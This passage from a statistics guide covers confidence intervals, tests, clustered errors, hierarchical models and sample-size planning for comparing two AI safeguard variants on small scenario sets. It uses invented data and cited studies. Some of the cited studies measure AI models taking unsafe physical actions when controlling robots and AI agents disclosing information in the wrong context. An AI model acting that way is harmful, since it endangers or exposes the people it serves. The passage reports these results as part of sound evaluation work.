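The studies by Newcombe, Tango and Fagerland's group come from medical statistics. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tests many of the same methods on data that resemble small AI evaluations. It also introduces evalstats, a Python package that selects a method automatically, and covers corrections for errors by automated judges.

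Arawjo's interval simulations used evaluations with 15, 30, 50, 80 and 100 items. Some of the data were synthetic, with success rates from 2% to 98%, varying similarity between the paired outcomes, and some extremely one-sided patterns. In one of these patterns, the first system fails on 10% of items and the second on 2%, and the first also fails on every item the second fails on. This is close to what a developer would hope to see from an improved safeguard. The other data were small random samples from large benchmark results, and Arawjo treated the result on the full benchmark as the truth.

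For a single success rate, Arawjo recommends Wilson's interval. On the synthetic data, its coverage averaged 95.3% and never fell below 90.8%. The normal interval's coverage averaged 82.6% and fell as low as 17%. The Jeffreys interval did about as well as Wilson's, and Arawjo preferred Wilson's only to keep the package's methods frequentist.

For paired differences, the recommendation is Bonett–Price. These are the results on the synthetic yes-or-no data:

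| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonett–Price | 97.9% | 91.7% | 26 points |
| Newcombe, paired | 97.8% | 91.0% | 27 points |
| Bayesian, paired | 97.4% | 89.0% | 27 points |
| Tango | 97.1% | 90.3% | 28 points |
| May–Johnson, with a minimum width | 96.2% | 80.0% | 21 points |
| Smooth bootstrap | 82.4% | 3.0% | 22 points |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 78.1% | 1.0% | 19 points |

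The May–Johnson interval was the narrowest of those with good average coverage, but Arawjo rejected it because of its worst case.

The top four methods are harder to tell apart than they look in the table. Each combination of settings had only 300 simulated data sets, so a true coverage of 95% can come out 2.5 points too high or too low by chance, and the lowest of many such estimates will look worse than the true value. Chance also inflated the tests' highest false-alarm rates. McNemar's exact test reached 5.3% in the same simulations, although its true rate can't exceed 5%. The mid-p test reached 7.7%, but the full enumeration by Fagerland and colleagues found nothing above 4.95%, so most of the excess is probably noise too.

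The Bonett–Price interval is more cautious than Tango's, which also makes it less likely to detect a real difference. When the true difference was zero, the Bonett–Price interval wrongly excluded zero in 1.2% of data sets and Tango's in 2.3%. When there was a real difference, Bonett–Price excluded zero in 20% of data sets and Tango's in 26%. Bonett–Price is a good default because its formula is simple and its coverage is reliable, but a developer who can run Tango's method loses nothing important by using it. As Arawjo notes, a 2014 review of 24 methods by Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake had already recommended Arawjo's choices, the Bonett–Price interval and the mid-p test. The review also endorsed Tango's interval. The ratesci documentation recommends a newer version of Tango's method that corrects for skewness, but the study behind that advice is still under review.

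The five bootstrap methods did worst. On synthetic paired yes-or-no data, their intervals had between 86% and 92% coverage with 100 items. On the benchmark samples, four of the five reached 95% with 100 items and the fifth had 94.5%, but with 15 items their coverage ranged from 78% to 90%. Arawjo's statement that no bootstrap interval for paired yes-or-no data reached 95% coverage even with 100 items is therefore true only of the synthetic data.

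The synthetic result is more relevant to safeguards because it includes many cases with few discordant items. In the one-sided example above, 8% of items are discordant, so a sample of 15 has a 29% chance of containing none. When that happens, the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 0 and misses the true difference of 8 points. With 40 items, this happens in fewer than 4% of samples, but samples with only one or two discordant items still give unreliable intervals.

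### The paired Bayesian interval

The Bayesian method in Arawjo's comparison comes from *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. It assumes that each variant has a hidden score in each scenario and that the outcome depends on whether the score passes a threshold. The two hidden scores follow a joint normal distribution with an unknown correlation. Each success rate has a uniform prior, and the prior for the correlation has a mean of one third and puts 81% of its weight on positive values. The method draws 10,000 combinations of the two rates and the correlation from these priors. It then weights each combination by how well it predicts the four cells of the paired table, resamples according to the weights, and takes the middle 95% of the differences between the two rates as the interval.

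Arawjo argues that Bonett–Price beats the Bayesian interval on worst-case coverage, false alarms and speed, but the advantage is small. The Bayesian interval wrongly excluded zero in 2.3% of data sets, well below 5%, and it detected real differences more often than Bonett–Price did (24% against 20%). It took about 5 milliseconds to compute, which matters in a simulation but not in a single comparison.

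More seriously, the method deteriorates above about 125 items, probably because of the sampling rather than the model. With more data, fewer of the 10,000 random combinations fit well, so the interval's limits depend on only a few draws. This is less of a problem with 40 scenarios, and using a million draws is an easy precaution.

An analyst who wants the probability that B is better can calculate it without Monte Carlo simulation. With a uniform prior for the share of discordant scenarios in which A fails, observing 8 such scenarios and 1 in which B fails gives a Beta(9, 2) posterior. The probability that this share exceeds one half, meaning that B is better, is 98.9%, compared with 97% from the analysis that ignored the pairing.

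### Where the simulations apply

Arawjo's benchmark samples are mostly questions with a single answer, such as school mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension. A few of the benchmarks concern safety or bias, but none of the data are simulated conversations. The lack of conversations matters less for yes-or-no outcomes, because the performance of these intervals depends on the number of scenarios and the probabilities of the four cells, not on whether a failure came from one answer or a 20-turn dialogue.

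Independence between scenarios matters more, because all the tests and intervals in this section assume it. They also assume one conversation per variant and scenario, so a developer who has run each of 40 scenarios five times with each variant can't enter the results as 200 pairs in McNemar's test. The evalstats package offers intervals for repeated runs, but Arawjo leaves their validation to later work.

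## Several conversations per scenario

Writing a new scenario takes an expert's time, but simulating another conversation from an existing one takes only computing time. Developers with few scenarios therefore often run each one several times. In this second invented data set, a developer ran each of 8 scenarios five times with A and five times with B.

| Invented data, scenario | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | All |
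|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures of A, out of 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 of 40 |
| Failures of B, out of 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 of 40 |
| Difference in points | 0 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27.5 |

The simplest analysis pools the 40 conversations of each variant and ignores which scenario they came from. The pooled failure rate is 29/80, or 36.25%, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.3625 × 0.6375 × 2/40) = 10.7 points. The observed difference of 27.5 points is 2.56 standard errors from zero, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. Half of the scenarios show no difference, however, and scenarios 2 and 3 account for 9 of A's 11 extra failures, so the evidence for B may be weaker than this p-value implies.

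### One difference per scenario

A safer analysis reduces each scenario to one number, the difference between A's and B's failure rates, and treats the eight differences as the data. Their mean is 27.5 points and their standard deviation is 39.9 points. The standard error of the mean is 39.9/√8 = 14.1 points, which gives

*t* = 27.5/14.1 = 1.95.

The analyst compares this with the *t* distribution with 7 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of scenarios. The p-value is about 0.09, and the 95% interval is 27.5 ± 2.36 × 14.1, or −6 to 61 points.

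Pooling the conversations ignores the similarity between those from the same scenario, which makes the standard error too small. It also ignores that both variants faced the same scenarios, which makes the standard error too large, so the two errors partly cancel. The pooled standard error is 10.3 points when each variant keeps its own variance. It rises to 20.5 points when calculated from each variant's eight scenario failure rates without pairing, and falls to 14.1 points when those rates are paired by scenario.

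The rest of the gap comes from the *t* distribution. Under the normal distribution, a value of 1.95 would have a p-value of 0.051. That assumes the standard error is known, but here it is estimated from eight numbers. Even if the differences between scenarios were normally distributed, their true standard deviation could plausibly be from 26 to 81 points. The *t* distribution allows for this uncertainty by using a multiplier of 2.36 instead of 1.96. With five scenarios, the multiplier would be 2.78.

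### Runs have no partners

Matching all 40 conversations per variant by run number, so that run 1 of A is paired with run 1 of B, would give 40 pairs for McNemar's test, but the pairing within each scenario would be arbitrary. The run numbers only record the order in which the software saved the files. Run 1 of A shares only its scenario with run 1 of B, and it has exactly as much in common with run 4 of B.

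The order still affects the result. In scenario 4, A fails three times and B twice, which produces one, three or five discordant pairs depending on how the failures line up. Over all eight scenarios, the possible results range from 11 pairs in which only A fails and none in which only B fails, to 14 and 3 respectively. McNemar's exact p-value for the same conversations therefore ranges from 0.001 to 0.013.

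All of these p-values are also too small if the conclusion is meant to cover other scenarios, because the 40 pairs are not independent. Nine of the discordant pairs come from just two scenarios. Averaging the runs within each scenario before subtracting avoids this problem, and the result doesn't depend on the order of the runs.

### The variance of the paired difference

In scenario *i*, let *p_Ai* and *p_Bi* be the true failure rates of the two variants and *D_i* = *p_Ai* − *p_Bi* the true difference. With *k* conversations per variant, the observed difference is *d_i* = *D_i* + *e_i*, where *e_i* is the error from running only *k* conversations. The conversations are independent given the scenario, so

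Var(*e_i*) = [*p_Ai*(1 − *p_Ai*) + *p_Bi*(1 − *p_Bi*)]/*k*.

Call the average of the square bracket over all scenarios *w*. This is the rerun variance of both variants together, the variance that would remain if the developer kept repeating the same scenarios. Let τ² be the variance of the true differences *D_i* between scenarios. (For simulated users, τ stood for a different spread.) The errors average zero in every scenario, so they are uncorrelated with the true differences and the two variances add up to τ² + *w*/*k*. The mean over *m* independently sampled scenarios therefore has the variance

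(τ² + *w*/*k*)/*m*.

More repeats per scenario reduce only the second term, while more scenarios reduce both. If the scenario set is fixed, differences between scenarios add no error, so the τ² term drops out and only *w*/(*km*) remains.

The invented data allow an estimate of both parts. For each variant and scenario, the analyst multiplies the observed rate by one minus that rate and then by *k*/(*k* − 1), which corrects for the small number of runs. Averaging the results across scenarios for each variant and adding the two averages gives *w* = 0.163, so *w*/*k* is 0.033. The eight observed differences have a variance of 0.159. Subtracting 0.033 leaves 0.127 for τ², so the true benefit of B varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of about 36 points. Variation between scenarios accounts for four fifths of the variance, and with eight scenarios, no number of repeats could bring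 the standard error below 12.6 points.

If only these eight scenarios matter, the standard error is √(0.033/8) = 6.4 points and the interval is roughly 15 to 40 points. An exact test combining all eight scenarios gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0014. If A and B had equal failure rates within each scenario, every way of splitting a scenario's ten outcomes between them would be equally likely. In scenario 2, where five of the ten conversations failed, only one of the 252 possible splits assigns all five failures to A.

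The same conversations therefore show quite clearly that B fails less often in these eight scenarios, but they don't show that it would in others. The pooled p-value of 0.01 does not measure the evidence for either claim. Miller calls a pooled standard error over repeated answers inconsistent, meaning it would not approach the correct value even with unlimited data.

Miller's formula is the same as the one above, except that each model can have a different number of repeats. He also calculates how much the variance can grow when the temperature is lowered to zero, where repeats add almost no information. If a model's probability of answering a true-or-false question correctly varies uniformly from 0 to 1 across questions, temperature zero triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. With many answers per question, this makes the total variance up to three times as large.

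### The sign-flip test

If the variants are equally good, a scenario that favours B by 80 points could just as easily have favoured A by 80 points. The sign-flip test uses this symmetry. The analyst lists all 2^*m* ways of giving the *m* differences plus or minus signs and calculates the mean for each. The p-value is the share of these combinations whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed mean.

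Eight scenarios give 256 combinations of signs, but flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing, so only the four non-zero differences matter. All four are positive. Of their 16 possible combinations of signs, only all positive and all negative give a mean this far from zero, so the p-value is 2/16 = 0.125. Four non-zero differences cannot give a lower p-value, however large they are. With one conversation per variant and scenario, the sign-flip test is identical to McNemar's exact test. Both tests need at least six non-zero differences for a p-value below 0.05.

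The test also yields an interval. The analyst subtracts a candidate value from all eight differences, repeats the test, and keeps the candidate if the result isn't significant. For the invented data, this interval runs from 0 to 60 points, close to the *t* interval. For scores other than yes or no, Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which replaces the sizes of the differences with ranks before flipping the signs. It also gives 0.125 here.

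*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) used the sign-flip test in a study of AI models that control robots. Each of its eleven tasks combines an innocent instruction with a danger in the scene, such as an order to clear away a knife when the only free space is a child's toy box. The study ran six models on each task ten times in six settings, which ranged from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. The rate of unsafe actions was 14% in chat and 47% in the simulator.

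Alt counted each task once, because episodes of the same task share its design. Pooling the roughly 650 episodes in each of these two settings would have put the difference almost 14 standard errors from zero. The increase appeared in all eleven tasks, so the sign-flip test gave its smallest possible p-value, 2/2^11, or about 0.001. This is still convincing, but it shows only that the tasks all changed in the same direction. An increase of 5 points in every task would have given the same p-value, so the size of the effect has to be judged from the interval.

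In a side check, Alt compared two programs for connecting one model to the robot. Twenty-three episodes were unsafe only under the first and 29 only under the second, and McNemar's exact test gave a p-value of 0.49. Repeated episodes of a task don't form natural pairs, so Alt presumably matched them by number. Matching them in another order would have changed both counts but not the difference of six, which is small enough that the mistake probably didn't affect the conclusion.

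The sign-flip test is exact if positive and negative differences of the same size are equally likely, which an average difference of zero does not guarantee. Suppose B lowers the failure rate by 90 points in one scenario out of ten and raises it by 10 points in the other nine, so the average difference is zero. In 43% of samples of eight scenarios, none of the rare ones appear, and with enough repeats per scenario all eight differences then favour A. The sign-flip p-value is 0.008, and the *t* interval is a narrow range around −10 points. Both methods wrongly indicate that A is better on average, and no analysis of those eight scenarios alone could reveal the error. Arawjo's evalstats package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, partly because simulations showed that controlling false alarms without losing power is hardest at about that size.

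### Clustered standard errors

Economists and other social scientists usually handle grouped data with clustered standard errors, which Miller brought to AI evaluation. His formula for a paired comparison keeps the individual differences but adds them up by cluster. Let *r_ci* be the *i*-th difference in cluster *c* minus the overall mean difference, and *n* the total number of differences. Then

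SE = (1/*n*) × √(Σ_*c* (Σ_*i* *r_ci*)²).

If the deviations within a cluster are unrelated, they tend to cancel before their sum is squared, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they all have the same sign, the cluster counts as a single observation. Subtracting run 1 of B from run 1 of A is harmless here, because the sum for each scenario is the same however the runs are paired.

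The correction can be large. Miller reports that the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and nearly twice the ordinary one on a set of school mathematics problems translated into several languages.

The formula works well with 588 clusters, but with eight it underestimates the standard error. For the invented data it gives 13.2 points instead of 14.1, because it divides the scenarios' squared deviations by 8, where the usual variance formula divides by 7. With the usual multiplier of 1.96, the interval is 1.6 to 53.4 points and the p-value is 0.037, so an analyst who followed the formula exactly would report a significant difference.

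The analyst can solve this problem by multiplying the standard error by √(*m*/(*m* − 1)), where *m* is the number of clusters, and using the *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom. When every scenario has the same number of conversations, this reproduces the scenario-level *t* interval exactly, so the clustered formula has no advantage. The clustered formula becomes useful when scenarios that share a persona or a theme form families of different sizes. A few large families can then dominate the estimate, and *m* − 1 overstates the degrees of freedom. Statistical packages offer a correction for this case called CR2, which adjusts for each cluster's influence and usually comes with its own calculation of the degrees of freedom.

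When scenarios have unequal numbers of conversations, the developer also has to choose how to average the results. Pooling counts every conversation equally, while averaging the scenario differences counts every scenario equally. In *SayDo*, one task had only a third as many simulator episodes as the others across three of the models, because two of those models never caused the spill that made the task dangerous. The change from chat to the simulator for these three models was −1.3 points with pooling and +4.2 points with tasks weighted equally. Counting scenarios equally is usually better, since the number of conversations from a scenario seldom reflects its importance.

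### Resampling scenarios

Bonás and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap to resample families of related scenarios. The analyst can resample the eight scenarios here in the same way, keeping all of each scenario's conversations together. The method requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution and works for almost any statistic.

For the invented data, the interval is 5 to 55 points, which excludes zero. No scenario favours A, so no resampled mean can be negative. The mean is zero only when every draw comes from the four scenarios without a difference, which happens in 0.4% of resamples. The interval would still exclude zero if only three scenarios favoured B and five showed no difference, although the sign-flip p-value would then be 0.25.

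The interval is too narrow for the same two reasons as Miller's uncorrected formula. With eight scenarios of equal size, the resampled means vary as if the variance had 8 in the denominator instead of 7, and their percentiles don't account for the uncertainty of the standard deviation. The *t* interval is wider by a factor of about (2.36/1.96) × √(8/7) = 1.29. The factor is 1.19 for eleven scenarios and 1.04 for 40.

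Alt knew of this weakness from a 2008 study of clustered data by the economists Colin Cameron, Jonah Gelbach and Douglas Miller, and calculated a *t* interval for every bootstrap interval in the main text. These are four of the eleven comparisons:

| Change of setting in *SayDo* | Bootstrap interval, points | *t* interval, points | Sign-flip p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat to simulator | 22.4 to 42.8 | 21.3 to 47.6 | 0.001 |
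| Single answer to continuous control | 7.8 to 36.0 | 6.3 to 40.6 | 0.014 |
| Answer about an image to written plan | 1.1 to 14.4 | −0.1 to 15.8 | 0.062 |
| Written plan to continuous control by text | −12.4 to 26.5 | −15.4 to 31.0 | 0.473 |

The step from image to plan is the only comparison for which the *t* interval includes zero and the bootstrap interval excludes it. The *t* interval is 1.2 times as wide as the bootstrap interval, as the calculation for eleven tasks predicts, and the sign-flip test supports the *t* interval's result. Alt therefore treated that difference as unresolved.

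Economists often use a refined version, the wild cluster bootstrap, which randomly flips the signs of whole clusters instead of resampling them. For a simple average of scenario differences, it amounts to the sign-flip test, so a developer with few scenarios can use that test directly.

### Generalized estimating equations

A plain difference isn't enough when the developer also wants to adjust for other factors, such as the language of the conversation. Generalized estimating equations extend regression to data with several conversations per scenario. The analyst specifies how the average failure rate depends on the variant and other factors, and makes a working guess about how similar conversations from the same scenario are. The analyst then uses a clustered standard error so that the conclusions don't depend on that guess being right.

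This protection depends on having many independent clusters. The guess does not affect the results for the invented data, because every scenario has five conversations with each variant. If the analyst models the difference in rates, the method gives a difference of 27.5 points with Miller's standard error of 13.2. The more common logistic form gives an odds ratio of 3.4, with an interval of 1.05 to 11.2. The two corrections for few clusters widen that interval to 0.7 to 15.9. Many programs apply neither correction by default, so an analyst with fewer than about 40 scenarios should check whether theirs does.

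### Mixed logistic models and their odds ratios

A mixed logistic model gives every scenario its own level of difficulty. In its simplest form,

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α + β*x* + *u_i*,

where *x* is 1 for variant A and 0 for B, and *u_i* is the difficulty of scenario *i*, drawn from a normal distribution whose spread the model estimates. Statisticians call *u_i* a random intercept. The odds ratio e^β compares A with B within the same scenario.

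The odds ratio within scenarios is different from the odds ratio of the average rates, and neither is a difference in rates. Suppose half of the scenarios are hard, with failure rates of 90% for A and 50% for B, and the rest are easier, with 50% for A and 10% for B. The odds ratio is 9 in every scenario. The average rates are 70% and 30%, so their odds ratio is only 5.4, and the average difference is 40 points. Averaging over scenarios of unequal difficulty moves the odds ratio towards 1, even when it is the same in every scenario. In the invented data, the average rates give an odds ratio of 3.4, while a comparison within scenarios gives about 11.

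Like any ratio, the odds ratio doesn't determine how many failures are prevented. An odds ratio of 9 corresponds to a difference of 40 percentage points in the example above, but only 7 points if B fails in 1% of conversations. To get the average difference, the analyst uses the fitted model to predict both failure rates for many scenarios drawn from the estimated distribution, averages each rate, and subtracts. Setting *u_i* to zero instead gives the failure rates for a scenario of middling difficulty, which can differ substantially from the averages. For example, if *u_i* has a standard deviation of 3 and that scenario has a failure rate of 12%, the average failure rate is about 28%.

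*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses these models in a typical way. It analyses repeated runs of the same prompts under several conditions, such as with and without web search, and reports odds ratios from models with a random intercept for each prompt. The intercept accounts for some prompts being harder than others, but it does not allow the effect of web search to vary from prompt to prompt.

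The same omission in a comparison of safeguards can make the interval far too narrow. In a model with only a random intercept, A's odds of failure are higher than B's by the same factor in every scenario, so all variation in B's benefit is treated as chance. For the invented data, this model would give a p-value close to the 0.0014 from the exact test within scenarios, although the analyst may believe that the result applies to new scenarios. The remedy is to add a random slope, which lets the effect of the variant differ between scenarios. The variance of this slope corresponds to τ² in the variance formula. Eight scenarios are hardly enough to estimate it, though, and fitting programs often set it to zero, which brings back the simpler model.

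*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) shows how much data a richer statistical model can require. Its model uses 29,923 observations from 1,117 tasks and 54 AI models. It lets the performance of AI agents vary by benchmark and by the software around them, because this variation can change rankings even when average performance stays the same.

NIST makes the strongest case for mixed models in AI evaluation. In AI 800-3, it compares them with simple averages, using simulated data and 22 language models' answers to three benchmarks. A well-specified mixed model gave similar estimates of accuracy on the wider population of questions, but with narrower intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, a simple average over questions gave the widest intervals. Using several trials per question narrowed them, and the mixed model narrowed them further. NIST notes that the mixed model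 needs more assumptions but also provides some ways to check them.

This advantage probably won't carry over to a comparison with eight scenarios. Twenty-two models answering the same questions provide much more information about each question's difficulty than two variants do, and the benchmarks have many more questions. According to Arawjo, NIST cautions that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any frequentist method.

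### Hierarchical Bayesian models

A hierarchical Bayesian model has the same structure as a mixed model, but adds priors for all unknown quantities, including the spreads. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, which also publishes the software, present such models as a general method for AI evaluation. They argue that with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, these models remain reliable but *t*-tests do not.

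Their main argument is partial pooling, in which each group's estimate also uses data from the other groups. In the invented data, B prevented all five failures in scenario 2, but five conversations per variant are weak evidence for a true difference of 100 points. With the variances estimated above, partial pooling keeps 80% of the distance from the overall mean and gives a difference of about 85 points, which is a better guess for scenario 2. The average over all scenarios stays at 27.5 points, however, because the upward and downward adjustments cancel when every scenario has the same number of conversations. A developer who only wants the average difference therefore gains little from partial pooling.

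The uncertainty of that average depends on τ, and with only eight scenarios the prior for τ can determine the result. If τ is 36 points, as the data suggest, the standard error is 14.1 points. A prior that lowered the estimate of τ to 10 points would reduce the standard error to 7.3 points, and the difference would look highly significant.

Luettgau and colleagues' example shows how this could happen by accident. They compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on 1,257 coding and 6,768 reasoning questions. Their prior for the spread between the two domains puts 95% of its weight below 0.2 on the log-odds scale, or about 5 percentage points near a rate of 50%. The scores were 47% and 84%, a far larger gap, and thousands of answers easily outweighed the prior, which eighty conversations would not do. Someone who used this prior for the variation in a safeguard's benefit would effectively assume that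 B helps equally in every scenario.

The example is also weak evidence for the claim about small data sets, since a *t*-test on the same scores found the same difference, with a *t* of 27.3. The overall score in *HiBayES* is about 65%, which a plain average of the two domain scores also gives, whereas pooling all questions would give 78%. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* tests small samples more directly. As the amount of data changed, the hierarchical model's estimates of how reasoning effort affects AI agents moved only a quarter as much as those of the cluster bootstrap. That stability is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the estimates are more accurate, because priors make estimates steadier either way.

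*HiBayES* concludes that two models perform equally well if the narrower of their two intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is best avoided because it makes equality easier to conclude with less data. In the first invented data set, A failed in 12 of 40 conversations, which gives a Bayesian interval of roughly 18% to 45%. If B had run only five times and failed twice, its interval would be about 12% to 78%. That interval contains A's, so the two variants would count as equivalent under this rule after only five conversations with B. Showing that two safeguards are about equally good requires the whole interval for their difference to lie within a margin chosen in advance.

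A hierarchical model is worth the effort when the developer wants estimates for individual scenarios or has useful results from earlier tests. The model should let the variant's effect differ between scenarios, and the analyst should refit it with a wider and a narrower prior on how much the effect varies. If the conclusion changes, it depends more on the prior than on the conversations.

### Which method to report

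| Second invented data set | 95% interval, points | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled conversations | 7 to 48 | 0.01 |
| Miller's clustered standard error, uncorrected | 2 to 53 | 0.04 |
| Cluster bootstrap | 5 to 55 | not calculated |
| Scenario-level *t*, or corrected clustered standard error | −6 to 61 | 0.09 |
| Sign-flip | 0 to 60 | 0.125 |
| Fixed scenario set | 15 to 40 | 0.001 |

For a conclusion about scenarios in general, the scenario-level *t* interval should be the main result. It takes one line in a spreadsheet and accounts for variation between scenarios without modeling it separately. The sign-flip test is a useful addition because it does not assume normally distributed differences and, with few scenarios, shows whether a significant result was possible. Above about 40 independent scenarios, the corrected and uncorrected methods give nearly the same results, so the developer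 can choose whichever is most convenient for the design.

The result for the fixed set is also worth reporting, if the report says it applies only to the scenarios tested. The developer should also publish the two failure counts for every scenario. In the invented example, these 16 numbers fit into two rows, and a reader can use them to recalculate every interval in the table and see that most of the benefit comes from two scenarios.

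## How many scenarios and conversations to run

A test with eight scenarios and five conversations per variant in each, as in the second invented data set, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 46 percentage points. Few safeguards improve that much in one revision. A short calculation before the first conversation would have shown the developer that the test was probably too small.

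### What to decide first

Planning starts with the smallest difference that would change the developer's decision. If variant B costs more to run and refuses more harmless requests, the developer may not want it unless it prevents at least 100 failures per 1,000 conversations, a difference of 10 percentage points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends starting with this difference because a result can be statistically significant and still too small to matter.

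The developer then has to guess the failure rates, usually from earlier tests of the current safeguard, because the variance depends on them. The remaining choices are the design (separate or shared scenarios, and how many repeats), the error levels and the statistical test. The usual error levels are a two-sided significance level of 5% and a power of 80%. Raising the power to 90% takes about a third more scenarios, which is often worthwhile when failures do serious harm. All the calculations below assume a single analysis at the end, because analyzing the results partway through changes the error levels.

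### Formulas for one conversation per scenario

Suppose the developer expects A to fail in 30% of conversations and wants to detect a drop to 12.5%, the rates in the first invented data set. Each variant gets *n* scenarios of its own. The test is significant when the observed difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, calculated as if both rates were equal. In 80% of experiments, the observed difference is larger than the true difference δ minus 0.84 standard errors, this time calculated from the expected rates. The power is therefore 80% when δ equals 1.96 of the former standard errors plus 0.84 of the latter. Solving for *n* gives

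*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*_A(1 − *p*_A) + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B))]² / δ²,

where *p̄* is the average of the two rates. For 30% and 12.5%, this is (1.134 + 0.476)²/0.175² = 84.6, so the developer needs 85 scenarios per variant and 170 conversations in total.

If both variants face the same scenarios, the calculation needs the expected share of discordant scenarios, ψ:

*n* = [1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − δ²)]² / δ².

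In the invented data, 9 of 40 scenarios were discordant, or 22.5%. The formula then gives 55.2, so 56 shared scenarios are enough, with 112 conversations. The same two failure rates can lead to very different sample sizes:

| Discordant scenarios | Shared scenarios for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 17.5% | 43 |
| 22.5% | 56 |
| 32.5% | 81 |
| 42.5% | 107 |

The top and bottom rows show the limits for these rates. The discordant share is at least the difference between the two failure rates and at most their sum, which it reaches when A and B never fail in the same scenario. A developer with no information about ψ can plan for the worst case of 107.

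The free program G*Power does this calculation for McNemar's exact test. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains that the user has to enter the proportion of discordant pairs and an odds ratio. In the invented data, the odds ratio is 8 because A alone fails eight times as often as B alone.

The number of scenarios is often already fixed, which limits how small a difference they can detect. If the two variants have different outcomes on 22.5% of scenarios, 40 shared scenarios give 80% power to detect a difference of about 20 percentage points. For the 17.5-point difference in the invented data, the power is 66%, and it would be only 48% with 40 separate scenarios per variant. The detectable difference also depends on the rates being compared. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of whether AI agents that operate computers disclose information in the wrong context,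 gives detectable differences of 11.7 points for a sample of 117 and 17.2 points for a sample of 50, but these figures assume that leakage is fairly rare. If both rates were near 50%, the smallest detectable difference with groups of 117 would be about 18 points.

For paired data, the assumed share of discordant pairs has a similar effect. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which searches for biases that language models do not mention in their explanations, assumes 20% discordant pairs when calculating its smallest detectable differences. This is cautious, because the observed share was between 5% and 20%. The smallest detectable difference is roughly proportional to the square root of the share, so with 5% discordant pairs the same sample could detect a difference half as large.

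### Exact tests and uneven power

These formulas rely on the normal approximation, so the developer should check them against the planned test. For the invented rates, McNemar's exact test has 78% power with 56 shared scenarios and needs about 60 to reach 80%. The mid-p version has 85% power with 56 scenarios and needs only about 51 to reach 80%. For separate scenarios, a common correction that approximates Fisher's test raises the requirement from 85 to 96 scenarios per variant.

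Power also does not rise steadily with *n*. The tester from the introduction ran ten conversations and rejected a stated failure rate of 20% after five or more failures. With an eleventh conversation, five failures have a p-value of 0.0504, so the tester needs six to reject the stated rate. If the true failure rate is 50%, the extra conversation reduces the power from 62% to 50%.

The power of paired comparisons jumps in a similar way, but with the number of discordant scenarios. If A is eight times as likely as B to be the one that fails in a discordant scenario, McNemar's exact test is significant 74% of the time with 9 such scenarios, 65% with 11 and 86% with 12. The developer cannot choose the number of discordant scenarios, so the jumps largely average out and overall power rises fairly smoothly with the total number of scenarios. For separate groups, it is sensible to calculate the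 exact power for several values of *n* and choose one after which power stays above 80%.

### Planning for the width of the interval

A developer who has to weigh the benefit of B against its price needs to know how large the difference is, and a significant result may leave that very uncertain. It is then better to choose the width of the interval. For a 95% interval that extends *h* on either side of the estimate, shared scenarios require

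*n* = (1.96/*h*)² × (ψ − δ²).

For the invented rates, an interval of ±10 points requires 75 scenarios if both variants share them, or 123 per variant if each has its own. An interval of ±5 points requires 299 shared scenarios, or 491 separate ones per variant.

A study sized so that the interval would just exclude zero if the observed difference matched the expected one has only about 50% power, because chance makes the observed difference smaller than expected about half the time. Here, that size is 25 shared scenarios, which is too few.

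### What a pilot is good for

Developers often calculate the sample size for their main test from a promising difference in a small pilot. This usually makes the main test too small. In a pilot with 40 shared scenarios, McNemar's exact test can't be significant unless the observed difference is at least 15 percentage points (6 of 40). If the true difference is 10 points, every significant pilot therefore exaggerates it by at least half. Promising pilots that aren't significant tend to exaggerate too, because developers seldom follow up pilots with poor results.

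If the developer plans for a difference of 17.5 points but the true difference is 10, the 56 scenarios give only 35% power. Detecting a 10-point difference with 80% power would take about 175 scenarios, assuming the same share are discordant. The developer should therefore base the formula on the smallest difference worth acting on, regardless of what the pilot showed.

Calculating power from the observed difference after the main test is no better, because the p-value already determines the result. A difference with a p-value of 0.05 always has an "observed power" of about 50%. *Capable but Careless* reports observed power above 99.7% for each of its four main comparisons, which adds no information beyond the large differences themselves.

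A pilot can help estimate the variance, but the plan should allow for error in that estimate. If 9 of 40 scenarios are discordant, the 95% Wilson interval for that share runs from 12% to 38%. At the upper limit, detecting a 17.5-point difference between the safeguards would take 94 scenarios, compared with 56 at the observed share.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how well pilots predict the precision of a larger evaluation. One test used *GSM-Symbolic*, a set of school mathematics problems in which many variants come from the same template. Qiu estimated the correlation within templates from some of the source questions, predicted how much the standard deviation of the score would grow with fewer templates, and checked the prediction on other questions. With six source questions in the pilot, the prediction error ranged from −38% to +20%, leaving out the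 most extreme tenth of the trials. With 15 to 24, it stayed between −12% and +16%.

A pilot like this can take more model calls than a full evaluation (2,560 compared with 1,600 in Qiu's case), so it is worthwhile only if the developer reuses the estimate. The developer can instead use results from earlier versions of the safeguard, which require no extra calls. On a benchmark of coding tasks, results from three earlier systems predicted the precision for a typical new one with a median error of 1%. But Qiu found that the correlation varied considerably between systems, so the developer should estimate it again from the final data.

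### Dividing a budget between scenarios and repeats

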